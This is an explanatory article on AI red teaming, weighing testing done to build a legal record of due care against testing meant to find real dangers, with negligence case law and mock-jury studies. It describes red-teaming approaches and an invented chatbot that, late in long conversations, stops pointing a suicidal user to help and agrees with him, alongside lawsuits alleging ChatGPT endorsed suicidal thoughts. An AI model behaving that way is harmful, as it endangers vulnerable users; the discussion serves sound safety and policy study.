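# Red teaming as a liability shield versus genuine discovery of danger

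## What red teaming is and the two purposes it serves

Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave, as an adversary or a careless user might. Armies did it first, and computer security experts adopted it later. Since the early 2020s, the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done it to their own products before release. A tester might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or pose as a distressed teenager to see whether it encourages self-harm. Any failure or weakness that a test reveals is called a finding.

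A company may want red teaming to provide evidence of due care, meaning the precautions a reasonable company would take, in case someone is harmed and sues. It may also want to learn the worst its system can do while there is still time to fix the fault or keep the product off the market. One exercise often serves both purposes, but they give the company reasons to choose differently when deciding what to attack, how long to continue and what to put in writing.

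### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the term to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organization, ran military simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The red team's job was to expose the planners' assumptions by thinking like the enemy.

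Computer security adopted the method before the name. In the early 1970s, the US government had teams try to break into its own computers. In one campaign, from July 1971 to August 1972, testers attacked DIAOLS, a Defense Intelligence Agency system, and eventually took control of it from a remote terminal. DIAOLS was never certified to hold information at several classification levels at once. Majumdar and colleagues write that by the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams assessing classified systems.

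A penetration test is a paid, authorized attempt to break into a computer system within agreed limits, and companies buy such tests partly to reassure their customers. Red teaming overlaps with penetration testing but is broader. While a penetration tester looks for ways in, a red team imitates a particular kind of attacker and also learns whether the defenders notice and how they respond. The security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a *red team* as a group authorized to imitate a potential adversary and to demonstrate what works for the defense. The federal security controls that ATO Pathways reproduces also list deception by email, by telephone or in person among a red team's methods.

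In an ordinary evaluation, the evaluator runs the model through a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and reports a score, so that other people can repeat the test and compare models. Unlike a red team, the evaluator isn't trying to make the model fail. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's AI red team says it tries to go beyond such benchmarks by imitating real attacks on complete products.

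The term "red teaming" has a "fuzzier" definition in AI than in its earlier uses, according to *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models in an event that the White House co-hosted. Participants mostly typed prompts, trying to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a math problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET noted that some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software than to breaking into a network, and that it leaves out attacks such as stealing the model. A year later, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) reported some gain in clarity but continuing doubt about how to do the testing.

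Official definitions of red teaming have stayed broad. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse "through various methods". These definitions could cover both an afternoon of typing offensive prompts and a six-month campaign by outside experts. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI testers would do better to treat their work as a branch of the older security field, which has mature tools and methods.

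### What a test does for a lawsuit and what it does for safety

In this kind of lawsuit, someone who has been harmed asks a court to make the company pay. A common ground in the United States is negligence, which requires the injured person to show that the company failed to take due care and that this failure caused the injury. A record of serious testing helps the company answer that charge, though how much depends on the standard of care the court applies. Such a record helps much less under strict liability, which makes a company liable for harm however careful it was. Before a US trial, each side must hand over relevant evidence in a process called pre-trial discovery, through which the injured person's lawyers can obtain an engineer's candid memo about a failure.

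One exercise can serve both purposes because looking hard for dangerous failures is a precaution that a reasonable company would take. If testers find a fault and engineers repair it, users are safer, and a dated record of the work gives the company's lawyers good evidence that it took care.

People who red team to find danger want different results from people who do it to build a record. A tester who finds a terrible failure on the last afternoon has helped the first group but created a problem for the second, because the company must now either delay the launch or go ahead with a document in its files showing that it knew. A final week with no findings helps complete the record, but it leaves those looking for danger unsure whether the system is sound or the testers were looking in the wrong place.

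Computer security researchers noticed the tension long before chatbots. Wood and Duggan wrote in 2000 that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one could lead people to share less about possible weaknesses, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) relate in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. A red-team finding also "does not establish compliance, safety, or legality", according to *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), a technical report on red teaming for company boards.

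### Two plans for the same chatbot

The table shows two invented plans for testing a chatbot that a company is about to launch to the general public, including teenagers. The first is meant to produce a record of due care, and the second to find the worst failures. Both plans are honest. The system card in the first plan is the document in which an AI company reports how it tested a model and what it found.

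| | Plan for the record | Plan for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the targets | Legal and compliance staff, from harms that regulators, published standards and competitors' reports mention | The testers, starting from user complaints and the engineers' own worries, and changing course as they learn |
| What access testers get | The finished product, through the same screen a customer sees | The product, plus a version without its safeguards, the hidden instructions it runs on, and engineers to question |
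| When they stop | When they have worked through the list, in time for the launch | When new lines of attack no longer turn up new kinds of failure, even if the launch slips |
| What they write down | Each category, the method, pass or fail, and the repair | Whole conversations, dead ends, hunches, and guesses at how much worse the failure could get |
| Who reads it | Lawyers and executives, then perhaps a regulator or a court; the public sees a summary in the system card | The engineers who can change the system and an executive who can stop the launch |
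| What a bad result triggers | A repair of that failure, a retest, and an entry closing the matter | A hunt for related failures, a repair of the common cause, and possibly a delay or cancellation |

Suppose the chatbot has a fault that appears only late in a long, gloomy conversation, when it stops pointing a suicidal user toward help and starts agreeing with him. A tester on the first plan sends messages about self-harm one at a time, gets a proper answer to each, and correctly records a pass. A tester on the second plan has read the complaints about an earlier version, notices that several mention talking all night, and keeps the conversation going until the fault appears.

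The two plans would also lead to different responses once someone had found the failure. Under the first, the developer would fix the model's behavior in that kind of conversation, and the model would pass a retest. Under the second, the testers would ask whether long conversations also weaken other safeguards, such as those on violence or eating disorders, and the executive would face an uncomfortable question about the launch date.

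A test plan designed to produce a record still has advantages. It covers common, dull harms as well as exciting ones, another team can repeat it, and an outsider can check it. Testers who follow their instincts may all end up looking for the same harms. A sensible company would want elements of both approaches.

### What early industry exercises looked like

Feffer and colleagues classified 104 research papers and studied six publicly documented exercises: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, DeepMind's tests of Gopher, Anthropic's separate tests of the first Claude and Claude 2, and the DEF CON event. The exercises covered systems from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't describe current practice. The companies may also have done more than they published.

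The six exercises had little in common. Some teams ran a single round of testing, while others used each round to choose the targets of the next. One exercise targeted risks to national security, but more of them targeted "harmful" behavior in general, without a precise threat model (a statement of which risks, and from whom, the test covers). Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task and could reach the model only through a programming interface. Hand-picked experts worked under looser limits, sometimes on a version without safety guardrails, and in two cases testing reportedly lasted six or seven months before release. The short sessions affected the findings, because some testers kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to provoke. Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt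 only with harms that people agree are unacceptable, such as leaks of private data.

Reporting was just as uneven. Three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behavior. One team released a full set of 38,961 attacks. No team gave its complete costs, and there was no common standard for what a report should contain.

Every exercise found problematic behavior, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the testers' position may be one reason. Insiders may never recommend blocking a release because they have a conflict of interest, and outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to stop it. By contrast, the spy agency whose system failed in 1972 had no customers to consider. The companies did describe repairs, but often too vaguely for a reader to tell whether they had dealt with the problem.

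The charge of "security theater" in the subtitle of Feffer and colleagues' paper comes from an older debate. *Beyond Security Theater*, on Schneier on Security, uses the phrase for measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. Feffer and colleagues used it more narrowly, for the habit of offering red teaming, in its loose public definition, as an answer to every worry about model safety. They warned that without standards for reporting and repair, the practice could shrink to "approval-stamping", where a company cites the test as an assurance and gives no details of what it found or fixed. They did not dismiss the tests, which in all six cases exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

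Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) later measured how much the wording of a test's instructions can affect its outcome in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to name each of three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same automated attacker used these versions to make 22,500 attacks on five openly available models. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by about 1.31.

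Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7 percent, against 14.4 without) and less often when the instructions defined harm explicitly (15.1 percent, against 18.7 without). The second result is awkward because a careful definition makes a test plan look rigorous to a judge or a regulator. It is also less certain than the first, since the definitions came with the original five sets of instructions and some other feature of those texts may explain the gap. The evidence about the kind of harm is firmer because the experimenters assigned it themselves. They write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

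A superficial test doesn't necessarily have a legal motive. Neither study by Feffer's group examined why companies tested as they did, and there are more ordinary explanations. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming work in China and traces many of the problems to resistance and inertia inside organizations. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 22 practitioners, reports that testing tends to cover risks that are easy to measure or have caused public controversy, as well as those that fit regulatory compliance.

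A test done for legal reasons can still be a good one. A company that expects a hostile expert to examine its files has a reason to hire capable testers, give them enough time and make sure the problems they find are fixed. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" when nobody tracks the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes. A lawyer preparing for a negligence claim would insist on records of all three steps. In some companies, the general counsel may be the only person with both a reason to delay a launch and the authority to do so.

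## How the law of negligence gives credit for testing

To win a negligence claim in the United States, an injured person must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. A record of red teaming can matter at each step, and it doesn't always help the company. Suppose the company tests self-harm with single messages only, then launches the invented chatbot that starts agreeing with a suicidal user late in a long, gloomy conversation. A man talks to it through the night and then kills himself, and his family sues.

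### The four steps of a claim

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A company owes that duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a suit against Google and the chatbot company Character Technologies over her teenage son's suicide. The judge wrote that the companies had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the chatbot to the public, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She was deciding only whether the complaint, if true, described a duty, and she pointed to its many allegations that the companies had known the risks.

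Testing can therefore hurt a company at this step. One that has red-teamed its chatbot for self-harm will struggle to argue that a suicide was unforeseeable. Not testing may not help much, because AI experts and the companies themselves have warned publicly of serious misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect those warnings to count as evidence that the misuse was foreseeable. OpenAI is contesting foreseeability in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it had no means of knowing the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

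A test record helps the company most on the question of breach. The family's lawyers would argue that a reasonable company would have tested long conversations. The company would produce its dated list of self-harm tests, showing the passes and the repairs, and a jury would usually decide whether that was enough. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* advises AI companies to stress-test their models and record the results, which it calls "a crucial defense in case of a lawsuit".

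To prove causation, the family would have to show that better testing would have exposed the fault, that the company would have acted on the finding, and that its action would have saved the man. The last step, harm, is easy to show in this case because he died, but it is harder when the injury is less tangible. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims in a suit over online gambling because it read the state's product liability law as requiring physical injury. A company that tests mainly to defend lawsuits therefore has little reason to look for harms such as election interference, which van der Merwe and colleagues say does not translate easily into physical injury or property damage.

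### When leaving out a test is negligent

Lawyers often explain breach with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, men from a tug in New York Harbor badly readjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier, and six barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee (its caretaker) had left the evening before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its owner wanted compensation, and the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless too.

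Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the size *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Judge Learned Hand put no numbers into his negligence formula when he decided the Carroll Towing case. He observed that a storm or a crowded harbor would raise the danger, but that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

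With numbers, the formula works like this. A company is considering a broader red-teaming exercise that costs $2 million. Without it there is a 1.0 percent chance that the product will cause $500 million of harm, and with it the chance falls to 0.4 percent. The relevant probability is the part that the precaution removes:

(0.010 − 0.004) × $500 million = $3 million.

The test costs $2 million and avoids $3 million of expected harm, so the company is negligent if it doesn't run it. Suppose another round would also cost $2 million and would reduce the chance of harm from 0.4 to 0.2 percent. That round would avoid only $1 million of expected harm, so the company may reasonably stop. A company can therefore meet its duty of care and stop testing well before a search for the worst failure would end.

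This calculation omits the likely cost of repairs and delay, which belongs in *B* because a test prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. If those add $1.5 million, the burden of the first test rises to $3.5 million, which reverses the answer. The company also has to estimate the probabilities before doing the testing that would improve its estimate, while a jury judges the decision knowing that a man has died.

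### What other companies do

Jurors seldom have figures like these. They are more likely to hear what other companies in the business do, because custom is evidence of due care. A company that tested as its competitors did can argue that it acted as a reasonable company would. Hand's earlier opinion in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) largely determines how much weight that argument carries.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had passed a safe anchorage without stopping. Their crews had no working radios, so they missed the weather reports. A northbound captain who did get a report took shelter, and three other tows followed him.

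Most owners along the coast didn't supply radios. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that common prudence is "never its measure", since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts ultimately decide what care is required, he wrote, and some precautions are so plainly necessary that their "universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Whitney reproduces the passage in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case exercise for economics students.

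Hand didn't need to go that far to decide the case. He found no settled custom on radios, because one company supplied them and the others left that to their crews. He wrote that where some had thought the device necessary, the court could at least say that they were right and "the others too slack".

If every AI company tests only single messages, each can point to the others, and custom protects them all unless a judge or jury is willing to look past it. This can happen without a conspiracy if each company simply asks its lawyers what the others are doing. A court would be freer to demand more if practice varied, as it did with the radios. Practice did vary widely in the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, and a plaintiff's lawyer would show the jury the longest and deepest of them.

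### What a manufacturer has to find out

Product manufacturers have a more specific duty, which asbestos litigation made famous. Clarence Borel installed insulation for 33 years, mostly in Texas, and died of diseases caused by breathing the dust. Judge Wisdom (1973) upheld the verdict for his widow in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* and held the companies that made the insulation to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". A manufacturer has to keep up with the science, and the court presumes that it knows what the science has shown. It must also test and inspect its own product rather than wait for others to discover the dangers, and the extent of its research "must be commensurate with the dangers involved".

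The law treats a company as knowing what reasonable inquiry would have revealed, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. No manufacturer had ever tested how its insulation affected the workers who used it, but this shared practice did not protect the industry.

*Borel* is only partly a negligence precedent. The jury found most of the manufacturers negligent, but it also found that Borel had been careless, and the award of about $79,000 rested on strict liability. The duty to test still mattered, because a seller had to warn only of dangers it could reasonably foresee. Wisdom wrote that this foreseeability requirement coincides with due care in a negligence case. A manufacturer that does too little research can also face punitive damages on top of compensation. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that courts have awarded them against companies that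 knew of an increased risk and failed to conduct adequate safety studies.

Wisdom's account of the medical evidence also includes a misleading test. In 1945 researchers examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95 percent of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty years or longer to show. In 1965 another team examined 1,522 members of an insulators' union and found signs of asbestosis in almost half. Among those with more than forty years' experience, over 90 percent had abnormal results. Like the shipyard survey, testing a chatbot with single messages can miss harm that takes time to appear.

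The *Borel* duty may not apply to chatbots. Courts have most often said that software is not a "product" unless it comes inside a physical one, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes a fundamental dispute over whether chatbots are products or services that deliver speech. If they are services, companies would still owe the general duty of reasonable care, but plaintiffs could not rely on *Borel* as directly to establish how much research a careful company does.

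### Standards and promises as a yardstick

Few jurors could say how a reasonable company red-teams a language model, so both sides will look for a written standard, ideally a statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts will often treat violating a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute protects people against the kind of harm that occurred. Courts also give considerable weight to a failure to follow the industry's safety standards. Compliance carries less weight, because courts usually treat obeying the regulations as necessary but not sufficient unless the legislature has said otherwise. A plaintiff may therefore still argue that due care required more.

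In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) extend this to voluntary guidance. They argue that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework could already influence a negligence case, because American courts judge conduct by reasonable practice and a respected framework is evidence of what that is. They cite the tugboat case as precedent. Their argument seems right, but it is a forecast about AI cases based on older ones.

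A company's own promises could serve the same purpose. If it publicly promises to test every model for suicide risk and then launches one without that test, the family's lawyers will read the promise to the jury. A cautious lawyer for the company might therefore prefer to promise "appropriate red teaming" without specifying the number of hours.

The official definitions of red teaming are so loose that a company could spend a single afternoon on it and truthfully say that it met the standard, which weakens the standard for everyone. A more exact standard could require conversations of a certain length, tests on a version of the model without safeguards, and a retest after each repair. It would be easier to enforce, but companies would also know when they could stop testing.

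### Whether legal credit makes systems safer

There is a good argument that testing for legal reasons makes people safer. Liability makes a company consider its users' losses as well as its own when it decides how much to test. Under the rule in *The T. J. Hooper*, one careful company can raise the standard for the rest. After *Borel*, a manufacturer gains little by arguing that it never looked for a danger. Juries can also consider details of a case that regulators did not foresee, which van der Merwe and colleagues count as an advantage in a fast-moving field. They add that an industry may find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency.

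Developers may get some of the benefit of testing without going to trial. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security that Decker and Rauhut did with judges, attorneys and insurers. It found that thorough records of how an operator manages its risks can reduce its exposure to liability and make insurance and financing easier to get. If AI insurers behaved the same way, a safety team could make a financial case for a bigger testing budget.

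The nuclear industry also provides a counterexample. Kierans and colleagues write that in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, serious safety problems persisted behind formal compliance procedures, in a system that encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They want documents to show that people engaged with new risks, and they warn against "checkbox compliance".

A court can easily establish from dates, invoices and signatures that a test took place. To judge whether the test was any good, it needs experts who can say what a capable tester would have tried at the time, and each side will hire its own. If courts give credit mainly for evidence that a test took place, companies will spend their money on producing that evidence.

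Courts can examine whether an inspection was adequate. In *The T. J. Hooper*, the owners of the sunken barges would have been excused from liability to the cargo owners if they had proved that they used reasonable means to make the vessels seaworthy. Hand found that they had not proved it. He wrote that the pump inspections were "perfunctory" and that adequate ones would have prevented the loss. A similar ruling on red teaming would make shallow tests legally worthless. But language models are more complex than pumps, and no team can try every conversation. A company whose chatbot failed could cite Hand's own concession that a gale will expose "weak spots which no diligence can discover".

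Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest in *Operational Agency* that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, which would shift attention from the paperwork to the system. The approach could work well when a safeguard was missing, but it would help less in a dispute about whether testers should have continued for another month.

Causation is the harder problem. A plaintiff generally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. The $2 million test cut the chance of harm from 1.0 to 0.4 percent, so it would have prevented six in ten such harms, and the odds narrowly favor the family. A $1 million test that cuts the chance from 1.0 to 0.6 percent avoids $2 million of expected harm, so a company that skips it is negligent under Hand's formula. But that test would have prevented only four in ten harms, so a family with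 no evidence beyond those odds would lose, as would every other family in the same position. A real jury would also hear about the particular fault and conversation, which could shift the odds substantially either way.

Causation can be hard to prove for other reasons. Many factors influence a suicide, as AEI points out, and jurors may doubt that a chatbot's words were decisive. When a criminal uses a model to hurt somebody, the developer can argue that the criminal's act was unforeseeable and broke the chain of causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that when a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company to sue.

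### No ruling on red teaming yet

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an AI company's red teaming was good enough. The Florida suit against Character Technologies settled before a court reached the merits. Duty, defect and causation were all unresolved in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case over a teenager's suicide, when Mondaq reviewed the litigation.

Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that the rest can take years or even decades. A free-speech defense could also end some cases before anyone examines the testing. AEI argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, which would defeat most negligence claims. However, Mondaq reports that courts have declined to treat the First Amendment as a complete bar to failure-to-warn claims.

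More cases that could produce a ruling are reaching the courts. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggested that court decisions could become the working standard for AI safety without federal law. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits that accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions or endorsing suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them.

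Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the October complaints accuse the company of rushing out releases without enough safety testing, but their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. A court could decide that charge by comparing the company's statements with what it knew, without deciding how much testing due care requires. Iowa's complaint comes closer to that question because it includes a separate count about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents.

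## How a test result becomes evidence against the company

Suppose the company with the invented chatbot chooses the more thorough of the two test plans. In March a tester plays a man whose wife has left him and keeps the conversation going until four in the morning. By then the chatbot has stopped mentioning the crisis line and has begun to agree that his family would be better off without him. The tester runs the same conversation ten times, and the chatbot fails in the same way three times. The engineers read her report and estimate that a repair would delay the launch by five weeks. An executive replies that few people talk to a chatbot for that long, so the repair can wait for the next version. The company launches in April, and in June a man kills himself after an overnight conversation with the chatbot much like the one the tester acted out.

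This company tested more thoroughly, and its tester wrote down most of what the family's lawyers need. If it had tested only single messages, it could have shown the court a list of passes.

### What lawyers can prove with one report

The family's lawyers would ask for the report and the executive's reply during pre-trial discovery, and they would probably get both unless the company could claim privilege. They would use the report first to prove that the harm was foreseeable. They could prove actual knowledge by reading out the report's date and the relevant paragraph, instead of arguing from constructive knowledge and paying experts to describe what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed.

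The report would also support a claim for failure to warn. A seller generally has to warn customers about a danger that it knows of and they can't easily see. If the company's help page promised that the chatbot directs people in distress to professional help, the jury could compare that promise with the tester's report. The family would still have to prove that a warning would have made a difference, perhaps by showing that the man's sister knew about the nightly conversations and would have stepped in.

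Punitive damages require more than carelessness. Bexis, who blogs about drug and medical device law, points out that the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, defines recklessness in terms of a "high degree of risk". Bexis adds that a product can double a risk and still leave it tiny, as when the risk goes from one in a zillion to two in a zillion. The two sides in the chatbot case would therefore argue over the tester's numbers. Three failures in ten is a high rate among people who talk all night, but the company would prefer to calculate the rate across all its users.

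The executive's reply could matter more than the report. In California, where many of the chatbot suits are pending, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages for reckless conduct must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must also connect that conduct to an officer, a director or a managing agent. If the finding had stayed with the engineers, the family might have won only compensation. This rule is awkward for a red team because its findings are useful only if they reach somebody who can stop the launch.

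If the company had fixed the fault and rerun the ten conversations before April, its own lawyers would want to use the report in its defense.

### The Pinto and the General Motors memo

The best-known American example of this kind of evidence comes from *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* In 1972 a car hit a Ford Pinto that had stopped on a freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. The jury awarded about $3.1 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. Ford's own crash tests had shown that a rear impact at about 20 miles an hour could push the fuel tank forward and puncture it. When a California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, it treated those tests as proof that Ford had known of the danger.

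Most people remember a different document, a cost-benefit study that Ford prepared because a federal regulator was considering a new safety rule. The study dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear impacts, as Viscusi (2015) explains in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*. Ford calculated that an $11 change to each vehicle would cost $137.5 million in total and bring $49.6 million in benefits. It valued each burn death at $200,000, roughly what courts awarded to a dead person's estate.

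That figure was far too low. Courts were mainly replacing the income a family had lost, not measuring what it is worth to prevent a death. Economists estimate the value of preventing a death from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for running a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they receive $9.1 million for the one death expected among them. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation was using $9.1 million when Viscusi wrote.

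General Motors made the same mistake in 1973, when its engineer Edward Ivey also valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all fuel-fed fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that a human life was "really beyond value", but this did little to help the company in 1999, when lawyers for six people burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu put his memo at the center of their case. They argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $1.1 billion. By Viscusi's calculation, a study that used a proper value for a life would have put the benefit at about $77 per car, enough to justify moving the tank.

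Jurors in these cases were responding to a company's knowledge of the danger as well as to bad arithmetic. After an earlier trial over a fire in a General Motors truck, a reporter interviewed the jurors and found that their "constant refrain" was "they knew". Viscusi also quotes Judge Easterbrook, who wrote in an escalator case that the injured passenger "presents himself as a person, not a probability". The many people the same design had protected do not come to court.

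A red-team report is more like Ford's crash tests than Ford's cost-benefit study. The executive's message about the five-week delay is more like the study, because in it the executive weighs a cost to the company against a danger to the public.

### An experiment with 489 mock jurors

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors punish a company for analyzing a risk. He gave each of 489 jury-eligible people one version of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A safer design would have cost $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths, at a cost of $4 million per life saved. The company had kept the original design. People had died, courts had awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design of later cars. Each person read standard jury instructions, then decided whether to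 award punitive damages and how much.

The versions differed in what the company had done before it chose the cheaper design. In the first, it had done no formal analysis and "thought there might be some risk" but didn't expect the risk to be significant. In another, it had compared costs and benefits, valuing each life at the $800,000 that courts awarded. In a third, it had valued each life at $3 million, the federal car safety regulator's figure at the time.

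A follow-up study tested two more versions on 206 people. In one, the company ignored a staff engineer's analysis. In the other, the company explained that similar studies had led it to strengthen doors and add stability controls, and that it had chosen design changes that might save more lives for less money. The table shows Viscusi's later summary of the results.

| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
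|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the regulator's figure had done what an economist would recommend. At $3 million a life, ten lives come to $30 million, which is less than the $40 million cost of the safer design. Under Learned Hand's formula, leaving out the safer design was not negligent. The mock jurors were just as willing to punish this company as one that had made no analysis, and their median award was ten times as high. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million served as an anchor, so people who wanted to make the company care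 more about safety felt they had to name a bigger number than the one it used.

The abstract of the 2000 study also reports that punitive awards were more frequent after an analysis, while the 2015 summary reports no change in frequency. Both report the larger amounts.

In the top row, a company that had a vague worry and looked no further still faced punitive damages from 85 percent of the mock jurors. When Viscusi lowered the price of saving a life to $1 million, the share rose to 92 percent. Not looking kept the median award down but did little to stop jurors from wanting to punish the company. Every company in the study had left the danger in place, so the experiment did not cover the kind a red team most hopes to work for, one that finds a danger and fixes it before selling anything.

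### How far to trust mock juries

MacCoun accepted the findings for the sake of argument but questioned Viscusi's explanation, which was hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun pointed out that everybody in the experiment knew about the deaths, so hindsight could not explain why one version of the case drew larger awards than another. Viscusi also had no evidence that people who read about an analysis thought the accident more likely. MacCoun suggested that ordinary people may instead disagree with economists about what deserves blame, and may find it worse to put a price on a death and accept it than never to have thought about it.

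The distinction matters to a company deciding what to write down. If jurors overestimate how predictable an accident was, the defense can show them how the risk looked at the time. But explaining the trade more clearly could make matters worse if they object to the trade itself. The last version in the sequel gives the defense some support. A company that explained the purpose of its studies did slightly better than one that had done none, although 76 percent still wanted to punish the company that explained.

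*Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (Lempert, 1999) criticized a related experiment by Hastie and Viscusi, who asked one group whether a railroad should stop running trains over track that safety officials considered dangerous. A second group learned that a train had since derailed there, spilling detergent into a river and devastating a trout hatchery, and decided whether to award punitive damages. A third of the first group decided against the railroad, compared with two-thirds of the second.

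Lempert found that the two groups had received different facts. Only the first group was told that derailments usually do little harm and that a typical train carried at most one tank car of detergent, and only the second was told that a court had already found the railroad negligent. He thought these differences alone could account for the result. The mock jurors had also watched a fifteen-minute video and decided alone, whereas real jurors sit through a trial and then argue with one another. Exxon, which was facing $5 billion in punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, had helped pay for the research. Lempert said the funding was a reason to check the work but not to dismiss it. Viscusi and Hastie (2002) called his account of their research "confusing and incorrect" in their reply, also titled *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*.

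His most damaging objection doesn't apply to the car experiment, because everyone in it read about the same accident, but his objections about short materials and missing deliberation do. Vidmar (2004) made those two objections to a wider set of mock-jury studies in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, noting that the simulated trials left out the defendant's arguments and its own proposals for the amount of the award. He also compared the experiments with real verdicts. Florida's state courts produced about 23 punitive awards a year between 1989 and 1998, and just over 7 percent of them, fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases.

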